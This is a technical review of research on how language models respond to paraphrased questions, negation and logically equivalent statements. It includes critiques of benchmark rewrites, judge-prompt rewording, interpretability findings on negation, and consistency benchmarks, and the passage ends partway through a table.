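Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a Llama 3.3 model to rewrite three benchmarks in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the grammar, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, the models lost an average of 7.72 points of accuracy after the synonym changes and 1.64 points after the grammatical ones. The researchers conclude that models rely more on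 surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence.

One of their examples casts doubt on this conclusion. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important for survival than others. The synonym changes affected the answer options as well as the question:

| Original option | After the synonym changes |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
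| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities |

"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory as well as a description of it, so a psychology student who knows the name can answer the original question from memory. If the question says "Ladder of necessities" instead, the same student has to work out which theory the writer means. Replacing "expectancy-value" with "anticipation-benefit" is worse, because it swaps the name of a particular theory of motivation for a phrase that doesn't name any theory. The new question may have the same correct option, but it tests something different.

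The rewriting model evidently didn't always follow its instructions to preserve technical terms. Kostić and colleagues don't report any human check of the rewritten questions, so the number of damaged ones is unknown.

The scores contain a clue. Larger models lost more points on MMLU, and Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that size doesn't make models robust. Damaged questions would have the same effect. Suppose the rewriting made a fixed share of the questions unanswerable except by guessing. Each model would then lose that share of whatever it had scored above 25%, and the better models would lose more points because they had more to lose. Google's Gemma 3 models fit this closely:

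| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost after synonym changes | Loss as a share of the score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

For the 21 models that scored clearly above 25%, the share lay between 15% and 24%, so the larger models' bigger losses are not a sign of greater fragility. The similar shares don't prove that the questions were damaged, because models that all depended equally on familiar words could produce similar figures.

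The results on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage, suggest the same thing. The researchers told the rewriting model to leave that phrase unchanged. Synonym changes then lowered scores by 3.38 points and grammatical changes by 2.72, on a scale that gives credit for partly matching answers, so the large difference between the two on MMLU nearly vanished. Protecting the answer phrase may not be the only reason, since SQuAD differs from MMLU in other ways too.

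*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of substituting synonyms and changing the grammar, in both people and language models. People rated the plausibility of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" from 1 to 7. For five pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, the score was the probability of the sentence. The study then calculated the correlation between the scores for two versions of each sentence, with 1 meaning a perfect correlation.

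| Versions compared | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Active and passive ("The laptop was bought by the teacher") | 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer") | 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

These synonyms are loose, since not every computer is a laptop. But people's ratings hardly suffered, so the looseness explains little of the models' drop. A better explanation is that a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are. "Purchased" is rarer than "bought", so even a model that understood both sentences perfectly should give them different probabilities. The human figures also average about 23 ratings per sentence, which smooths out individual inconsistencies. The experiment supports the claim that words matter more than grammar, but only for sentence probabilities in pretrained models. It doesn't show that a chatbot would answer a question differently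 if a word were replaced with a synonym.

Some researchers do have people check their paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues asked graduate students whether pairs of sentences from ParaRel were paraphrases, and Faghih and colleagues asked annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". If a share *f* of paraphrases is faulty, and faults occur independently, the chance that a set of *k* paraphrases contains at least one faulty one is

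1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If *f* is 5% and *k* is 8, this is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the reported rates of agreement.

| Paraphrases | Pairs checked | Agreement | Sets of eight with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 156 | 95.5% | 31% |
| GSM8K | 380 | 92.4% | 47% |
| MATH-500 | 180 | 94.6% | 36% |
| SimpleQA | 460 | 96.9% | 22% |
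| TruthfulQA | 232 | 98.0% | 15% |

Some of the disagreements will be the annotators' own mistakes, and Elazar and colleagues corrected many of the problems their check revealed. Even so, a large minority of sets could contain a fault despite very high agreement rates.

How much faulty paraphrases matter depends on the measure. If a measure requires a model to be right on every wording, one faulty paraphrase can make the model fail. Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with each paraphrase they added, and they attribute this to growing confusion in the models. The share would also fall for a flawless model if each new paraphrase had a small chance of being faulty.

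The mismatch rate is less vulnerable to faulty paraphrases because it compares the original grade with the most common grade across all wordings. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that at least five of eight are faulty is about 1 in 65,000. But the faults may not be independent, because a paraphrasing program may mishandle the same awkward sentence every time.

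Faghih and colleagues checked this by repeating their GSM8K analysis with only those paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised human agreement from 92.4% to about 97.7%. Mismatches fell for the strong models but hardly changed for the weak ones:

| Model | Mismatch rate, original filter | Mismatch rate, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
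| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

Faulty paraphrases may thus have caused between a third and a half of the two GPT models' mismatches. They could also explain why GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K was 4.3 points lower when averaged across all wordings than on the original wording. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and each led to an answer marked wrong, the average would fall by about 6 points.

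### The same question twice

Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 would disappear in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, providers process several users' requests together and split the calculations across many processors. Other requests arriving at the same time can therefore change the rounding, and with it the model's probabilities.

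These changes are tiny. According to *M-GATE* (2026), they affect the few items on which a model gives two options almost equal probability. In models that reason at length before answering, one early change can alter the rest of the reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines the token probabilities directly and concludes that models are less affected if their probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and their answers are short.

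Estimates of the overall effect vary widely. Messing cites an experiment in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine points. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the October follow-up to *Same Question, Different Answers*, repeating a question changed the correctness of at most 4.9% of answers. So each study of paraphrase needs its own baseline, from the same models and the same kind of question.

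Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured a baseline of this kind for five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. The models rated answers, summaries and conversations, and the researchers worded the instructions for each kind of rating in five ways. They also gave the reworded instructions to ten people. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the ratings agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

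| Raters and conditions | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Models, identical instructions, temperature close to zero | 0.89 |
| Models, identical instructions, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Models, reworded instructions, temperature close to zero | 0.40 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |

Rewording the instructions disturbed the models' ratings about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7 did. The baseline comes from only 100 samples per model, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.40 is too wide to be a rounding error. The 0.40 is an average over the detailed results. Subasic and colleagues also report an overall figure of 0.24, which would make the effect larger.

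Annotators gave the rewordings an average of 76 out of 100 for preserving the original task. In one pair, the first version asks whether a response is understandable and the second whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter requirement. The human ratings measure how much such differences affect people who follow the instructions, and people still agreed far more than the models did. The models' agreement also varied by task, averaging 0.69 when they judged whether an answer was faithful to the evidence and 0.26 when they judged the overall quality of a conversation.

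Bellibatlu and colleagues built the baseline into every comparison. They put 880 items to 25 models acting as judges, and showed each item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. The effect of rewording is then

agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

If a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when the wording stays the same and 92% of the time when it changes, rewording has lowered agreement by 5 percentage points. This subtraction makes a judge that often contradicts itself on identical wording look robust, because its agreement is already too low to fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from cases in which agreement between repeats was below 90%.

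Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. The loss was largest when the models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, roughly three times the loss on the next task. Misread answers are an unlikely cause, because the models had to choose from a few fixed labels such as "YES" and "NO".

Results on other tasks are mixed. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) reports that models' judgements about online discussions stayed broadly consistent across five versions of the instructions, two of which added warnings against intervening too much. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from a fixed dataset. Each prompt gave very similar lists on repeated runs, but two prompts with similar wording gave different lists. Chance can't explain that difference, but a faulty paraphrase might,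 because the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis.

Repeats at temperature zero can also make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 51% and "Lyon" 49%. It will answer "Paris" nearly every time, until a rewording shifts the probabilities by two points and reverses the answer. Sampling several answers to each wording avoids this problem, because a small shift in probability then only slightly changes how often each answer appears. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* sampled answers this way and still found an effect of wording beyond chance in nearly every comparison.

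### The flips that remain

For judging tasks, the effect of wording remains after all three checks. The experiment by Subasic and colleagues comes closest to applying them together. It used a fixed set of ratings, had people work from the same rewordings, and used repeated runs as a baseline.

In question answering, how much of the instability comes from the tests depends on the model and the subject. Weak models' mismatch rates on GSM8K are well above any that rounding produced in the October follow-up, and they barely changed when Faghih and colleagues removed doubtful paraphrases. GPT-4.1's remaining 2.0% is within the range that identical runs can produce, so there is no clear evidence that wording affects its school arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4.1's answers to 31 of 405 questions (7.7%) changed between right and not right, and annotators accepted 98% of the paraphrases. Wording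 probably caused most of those changes, though Faghih and colleagues didn't repeat the stricter filtering or measure a baseline for GPT-4.1 on that benchmark.

Evidence on newer models is thinner. Subasic and colleagues argue that the effect persists in GPT-5.1, but they measured how well its ratings agreed with GPT-4o's. Agreement was high on objective tasks (a kappa of 0.82) and low on summaries (0.25). Neither figure shows whether GPT-5.1 changes its ratings when someone rewords the instructions.

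## Do models take account of the word "not"?

Adding "not" to a question barely changes the wording but should change the answer, which makes negation the reverse of the paraphrase test. For example, "Madrid" is the right answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" and a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Negation appears in over 28% of sentences in books and about 9% in Wikipedia, according to counts cited in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026). It takes many forms, including parts of words ("unable", "careless") and phrases ("no longer"), but most researchers have tested only a few words such as "not" and "never".

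### From BERT to the first chatbots

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added a negation to almost 43,000 cloze queries. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group of queries, covering about 20,000 facts, the model's first choice was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time. Kassner and Schütze also trained BERT to label sentences about an invented set of facts as true or false. It classified every new sentence correctly, so this kind of network can learn what "not" does.

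Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, compared the probabilities BERT gave to true and false endings of negated sentences. For example, after "A robin is not a ___", "tree" is true and "bird" is false. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 0% of such sentences. The sentences came from a 1983 experiment on people, whose brain responses also showed a preference for "bird" after "not". But those responses reflect what a reader expects in the first fraction of a second, not what the reader would say when asked.

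In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) had pretrained models complete sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of ___" and checked the answers against a list of wrong endings for each sentence. Under 15% of the models' top predictions, weighted by probability, were on the lists. That figure understates the errors, because the lists don't include every wrong ending. Larger models did worse, and the smallest, with 125 million weights, did best. On tests of reasoning with negated sentences, only the instruction-tuned models did better than chance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a later test with about 400,000 sentences as evidence that further training doesn't remove the problem entirely.

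### Eight models and 105,048 questions

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues ran a much larger test that included recent commercial models. They took questions from six benchmarks: two about real-world facts, two about invented people and places, and two about pictures. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing questions such as "Who isn't the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" and "What is by no means the capital of India?"

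OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous, and that the negation applied to the whole original question. It rejected 17% of them, many because "never" adds a claim about time. This left 105,048 pairs, and the researchers reserved about half for the final test.

Each model received the original question and the negated one separately. Yoon and colleagues considered only cases where the first answer was correct, and had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether the second answer meant the same as the first. Human annotators agreed with 98% of its judgements on a sample of answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged its own answers, but the annotators didn't check those judgements.

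| Model | Original question right | Answer changed under negation | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

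The models therefore repeated their originally correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases. (Llama and OLMo can't process pictures, so their averages cover four benchmarks.) When a model did change its answer, the new answer was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time, such as one city replaced by another. A changed answer can still be wrong. For example, if a question asks about a person's occupation, the new answer could be a second occupation that the person also has.

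The six open models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them, though the strength of this link varied by model. One might expect the opposite, since a model that is confident about the capital of Spain should easily be able to name another city. Models also reused certain answers across many negated questions of the same type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, a model was less likely to change its answer if the original was one of these reused answers.

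### How "not" affects the computation

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, a list of numbers represents each token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and groups of artificial neurons then modify the result. The list for the prompt's last token determines the first token of the answer.

Yoon and colleagues studied this process in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using activation patching. This method takes part of the model's internal computation for one prompt and puts it into the computation for another, such as the same question without "not". If the model's preference then shifts toward the answer it gave to the first prompt, that part helps cause the difference between the two answers.

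The effect of "not" reaches the last token mostly by an indirect route. In the question about Spain, "not" first affects the words "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11. These and other words then affect the last token in layers 22 to 25. Patching the path from the category words ("the capital of") to the last token moved the model's preference 21.9% of the way back to its value without the negation. Patching the direct path from "not" to the last token moved it only 1.3% of the way.

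Negation changes a model's activations at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it in one of the middle layers, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Subtracting it worked much less well in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the signal may be less important or less uniform in those models.

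The signal causes several changes in later layers. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer. One head in layer 31 normally directed 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain", but only 8.6% when the question was negated. Other heads support the whole category of answers, such as cities. Certain neurons then favour a particular city, such as Paris, and tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answer is different.

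The researchers tested whether these components matter by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the negation. This restored the original answer in 56.3% of cases. It also moved the model's preference 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen components.

When the model failed and repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The head in layer 31 reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 38.1% to 17.2%, whereas in successful cases it fell to about half that level. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons made the model abandon about 41% of its repeated answers.

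In accounts of human negation, a person first thinks of the original answer and uses it to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with the models, which weaken the original answer and strengthen a favoured one. This fails if the original answer isn't weakened enough, or if it is the favoured one. The experiments support this description of the failures, at least in small open models, but they don't explain why confident answers are harder to overturn. The researchers tested whether the attention heads gave the original answer more support in the failed cases, and found no sign of this in any of the four models.

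### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change in the scores that negation already produces and multiplies it by a number β:

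target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

When β is 1, the target is the model's unchanged scores for the negated question. The method uses the smallest β, from 1 up to a limit of 20, that puts another token far enough ahead of the original answer. The required lead equals the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the question without "not", so the correction is stronger when the model was more confident in its original answer.

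Suppose the model gives these scores:

| | "Madrid" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Spain?" | 10 | 6 |
| "What is not the capital of Spain?" | 8 | 7 |
| Change caused by "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Target scores, with β = 8/3 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

Without negation, "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 points. Negation reduces this lead to 1 point, so the model still answers "Madrid". Multiplying the 3-point drop by β = 8/3 makes it 8 points, which puts "Paris" 4 points ahead. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward this target, while a second term penalises changes to its answers when there is no negation.

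The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the factual benchmarks and compared ALiT with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative answer. Unlikelihood training makes the original answer less probable, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original. The table shows results on the other five benchmarks. Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one.

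| Training | Answer changed | Right kind of answer | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

ALiT was the only method that greatly increased the number of changed answers without making them much less varied or often of the wrong type. The model's average score on four general benchmarks barely fell, from 78.0% to 77.7%. Yoon and colleagues report that after ALiT the model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases where the original answer was its top choice and 67.1% of cases where it wasn't. Those rates can't average to 85.0%, so they must cover a different set of questions or contain an error.

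A more serious limitation is that every negated question in the test requires the model to drop the original answer. A model that had merely learned to avoid the obvious answer whenever it saw "not" would get a perfect score. The test has no double negations, which would expose such a model because they should restore the original answer.

### Is "not" a slip?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, because anything other than Madrid is a correct answer. Someone who received it in an email might well assume that the "not" was a typing error and reply "Madrid". A model that answers "Madrid" may likewise be guessing what the user meant. This would also explain the link with confidence, because the more obvious the original answer is, the more likely it is that the "not" was a mistake. Yoon and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject questions for being unnatural, and they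 didn't ask people to answer the questions.

Some of the questions are less open to this objection. A user is unlikely to type "by no means" by accident, although the published results don't separate the four forms of negation. The questions about invented worlds come with documents that limit the sensible answers, and a few are fairly natural, such as "Who never influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" from the benchmark SynthWorlds. Five of the eight models changed their answers least often on SynthWorlds, including GPT-5.6 Luna (31.6%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (34.9%), so typing errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But SynthWorlds contributed only 840 of the 105,048 pairs, and its questions take several steps to answer, which may itself make them difficult.

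Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, had raised a similar objection to "Birds cannot ___". The sentence can be sensible, for example as a remark about some ostriches, and on its own it doesn't show what the speaker means. They instead gave models a short context, such as "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___". The best model, a version of RoBERTa-large with extra training, wrongly repeated the activity in about 8% of such cases. When the context said that the person did like the activity, the model repeated it about 52% of the time.

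But those two versions differed in more than the negation. The positive one said that the person "tries to" do the activity "as often as possible". *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) used sentences that differed only in whether each half was negated, and added further controls. Several models that had seemed sensitive to negation, including BERT-large, failed these controls.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on sentences in which "not" has a clear purpose, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". They compared the scores each model gave to two possible answers, one correct with the negation and the other correct without it. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is about what guessing would produce. Adding the negation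 shifted the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but the shift was often too small to change which answer scored higher.

This agrees with what Yoon and colleagues found inside their models. Zhou and colleagues, however, attribute the failures to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they disabled attention in those layers, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to 64–69%. Both explanations could be right, since a weak correction and a strong association would each make the wrong answer more likely.

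### Negation in natural text

Models do better with some everyday sentences. Ettinger also tested sentences that someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", where "easy" is true and "difficult" is false. BERT-large preferred the true ending in every natural negated sentence and in none of the less natural ones. The set had only 16 items, and Ettinger suspects the natural sentences were easier because similar ones are common in the training text.

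CondaQA is a larger test based on real writing. Its developers took 1,289 Wikipedia passages containing negation and had people edit them, according to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). One edit paraphrases the negated statement, another changes which part of the sentence the negation applies to, and a third removes the negation. The questions are about the passages and need not contain "not" themselves, so there is no reason for a model to treat the question as containing a mistake.

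In Tan and Blanco's results for several small models, BERT-large was right on both the original passage and its paraphrase for 44.2% of groups, but on both the original and the version without negation for only 12.4%. Its overall accuracy was 46.3%, so when it was right on the original, it was nearly always right on the paraphrase too, but usually wrong when the meaning changed. A version of RoBERTa-large with extra training on negation did much better, scoring 64.6% and about 50% on the same two measures.

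*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested a more recent model, GPT-4o-mini, on medical guidelines. The model answered 56.3% of questions about narrative guidelines correctly, but only 31.6% of those where the right answer was "No". One guideline stated that adding dry needling to physical therapy for neck pain "provides no added benefit", but the model answered "Yes" when asked whether it provides additional benefit. A general tendency to say "Yes" could produce the same errors, and the study didn't pair each statement with a version without the negation, so the low score can't be attributed to negation alone. Testing models as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on CondaQA's edited passages would separate the two causes.

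## Do models treat logically equivalent statements alike?

Two statements are logically equivalent if each follows from the other, so a model should accept both or reject both. Negating a statement twice is one of several ways to produce an equivalent one. The first "not" should reverse the model's answer, and the second should restore it.

Entailment often runs in only one direction. Anyone who accepts the premises "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" must also accept the conclusion "Blackbirds have wings", but someone who thinks that only some birds have wings can say either yes or no about blackbirds. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, therefore scored a model's answer to the conclusion only if the model had accepted both premises. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests for the same kind of failure with 3,200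 sets of questions. Seven models accepted the premises and denied the conclusion at rates of 17% to 58%, depending on the length and structure of the reasoning. GPT-4's rate fell from 18.7% to 9.1% with repeated questioning and a reminder of the premises.

Researchers often group both kinds of link under "consistency". The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), for example, lists negation and symmetry alongside transitivity (if X entails Y and Y entails Z, then X entails Z), which runs one way. The main two-way forms are these:

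| Form | Example | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | If it is raining, the ground is wet | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining |
| Double negation | Cats are mammals | It is not the case that cats are not mammals |
| De Morgan's laws | Ann and Bob are not both at home | Ann is not at home or Bob is not at home |
| Symmetry of identity | Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space | The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova |
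| Complementary questions | Is an albatross an organism? | Is an albatross not an organism? |

Llama 2 70B answered "yes" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?", according to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025). The questions aren't equivalent, but the answer to one settles the answer to the other. The model's answers may not be contradictory, because an English speaker can ask the second question to express surprise that anyone would deny it, and "yes" then means "Yes, it is".

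### Which rewritings cause errors

Gu and Chen built 350 families of five questions each and reported results for each kind of rewriting separately. All but the last two rows of the table give the share of families in which a model answered both the base question and the rewritten one correctly. The tests date from April 2026.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | 72.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
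| Double negation | 84.6% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single negation | 94.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Passive voice | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Base question alone | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| All five questions | 60.3% | 86.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini handled the passive voice almost perfectly and had the most trouble with contrapositives, but the "contrapositive" label covers different tasks. In the family about rain, it refers to a rewritten premise. In a family about cats, it refers to the question "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which isn't a contrapositive in the usual sense.

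GPT-5.4 failed 47 families, and 25 of them were in the nested negation category. One question in that category puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals" and asks whether the result is true. The correct answer is "No", though many people would need to work it out on paper. Gu and Chen suggest that stacked negations are much harder for models than for people, but they didn't test people on these questions.

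Making GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94% but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". Overall consistency stayed at 86.6%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, all of which were wrong according to the answer key.

Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. The model may instead have applied a stricter logic than the answer key. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" doesn't entail "Some unicorns are white", because the first statement counts as true if there are no unicorns. If the questions rely on inferences like this one, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, and a model that reasons more carefully will give it more often.

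### What a score for a whole set means

ConsistencyBench, a 2026 benchmark presented in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, combines tests of logical equivalence with tests of one-way entailment. Its 1,904 questions are grouped into 493 sets. A model can fail a set by affirming a conditional but denying its contrapositive, or by accepting every step in a chain of reasoning but rejecting the conclusion.

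GPT-4.1 did best of 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but its answers were all consistent with each other in only 46.7% of question sets (set-level consistency). This gap was 36 points for GPT-4.1 and as large as 57 points for another model.

Some gap is unavoidable. A set contains 1,904 ÷ 493 ≈ 3.86 questions on average. Suppose that a set counts as consistent only if every answer is right, and that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on a linked question neither more nor less likely. The expected share of consistent sets is then

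0.83^3.86 ≈ 0.49

GPT-4.1's 46.7% is close to this. On these assumptions, the 17% of wrong answers explain nearly the whole gap, so it isn't evidence of a further defect.

Still, independent errors are themselves a bad sign. If a model had a settled but mistaken view about a conditional, it would be wrong about the contrapositive as well. Its errors would collect in a few sets and leave the others untouched, and in the extreme case 83% of sets would be entirely right. GPT-4.1's errors seem to be scattered about as widely as chance would scatter them. (Uneven difficulty complicates the comparison. If a model gets three questions in a set of four right 95% of the time and the fourth 47% of the time, its accuracy is still 83%, but independent errors would leave only 40% of the sets entirely right.)

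The 57-point gap is harder to explain. If errors were independent, sets of 3.86 equally difficult questions would produce a gap of *p* − *p*^3.86, where *p* is the accuracy, and this never exceeds 46 points. The model with this gap must have errors spread more evenly across the sets than they would be by chance. This would happen if it nearly always failed one kind of question and most sets contained one.

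All this assumes that a consistent set has no wrong answers, but the abstract of *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* doesn't define the term. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the answers could all be true together. The choice of definition matters little for equivalent statements but a lot for one-way entailment. The table shows the results that independent errors would produce on three yes-or-no questions, each with the correct answer "yes" and an accuracy of 83%.

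| Set of three questions | All answers right | Answers can be true together |
|---|---|---|
| Three equivalent statements | 57% | 58% |
| Two premises and their conclusion | 57% | 88% |

For the premises and conclusion about blackbirds, the answers contradict each other only if the model says "yes" to both premises and "no" to the conclusion. If errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 12%. If ConsistencyBench uses the looser definition and many of its sets are like this one, 46.7% is much worse than independent errors would produce.

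*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* also proposes a repair method, Consistency-Guided Decoding, which requires no further training. The method checks a model's answers to linked questions, using a program that classifies whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and then revises answers that conflict. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by 6.6 points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points.

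The two average gains are closely related. If a model's accuracy rises from 83.0% to 85.8% and its errors remain independent, the share of entirely correct sets rises by 6.7 points. The expected rise is smaller for a less accurate model, so the method may have removed more contradictions than improved accuracy alone would remove.

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that queries a model about a statement and its negation. If the answers conflict, the model is prompted again to choose between the two consistent alternatives. The method averaged four to five model calls per question, which would be expensive for a heavily used chatbot.

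Models also contradict themselves more often when the setting changes between questions. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam asked four models 120 pairs of linked questions. When the developer's instructions or the request to reason step by step differed between the questions in a pair, the two answers contradicted each other about twice as often as when the setting stayed the same.

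### Recognising a contradiction

A model might contradict itself across separate prompts but still recognise a contradiction when all the statements appear in one prompt. *LogiConBench* (2026) tests this ability to recognise contradictions, using program-generated examples.

The program starts with a simple statement, *p*, and links it to others such as "not *p*", "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*". Each link rules out some combinations of truth values. For example, *p* and "not *p*" can't both be true. The program picks two to five statements from this network and follows the links between them to find every possible combination.

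It then produces equivalent formulas by applying rewriting rules. One kind of rule removes "if and only if", so that "*p* if and only if *q*" becomes "if *p* then *q*, and if *q* then *p*". Others convert a formula to a standard form. In conjunctive normal form, for example, "and" joins groups of statements, and only "or" joins the statements within a group, so "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" becomes "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)". Finally, templates turn the formulas into English sentences with randomly chosen nouns, verbs and adjectives. (The version of the paper under review describes "*p* or *q*" as implying *p*, which is backwards. The best models agreed with up to about 95% of the program's labels, so the mistake is probably confined to the text.)

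In the first task, the model receives statements labelled true or false and has to say whether the labels contradict each other. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 90% to 96%. GPT-4o scored 39% to 47%, which is worse than guessing, so some of its replies may have been in the wrong format.

The second task is to list every possible combination of truth values. GPT-5 did best again, but it produced a completely correct list only 34% of the time on average, and most other models almost never did. *LogiConBench* attributes these failures to weaknesses in structured reasoning and systematic search.

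A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that *k* statements have 2*ᵏ* combinations, and misjudging one combination makes the whole list wrong. The table compares GPT-5's results with those of a hypothetical model that judges each combination independently, with the same accuracy GPT-5 showed in the first task.

| Statements | Combinations | GPT-5's accuracy on one combination | Expected share of perfect lists | GPT-5's share of perfect lists |
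|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 41% |
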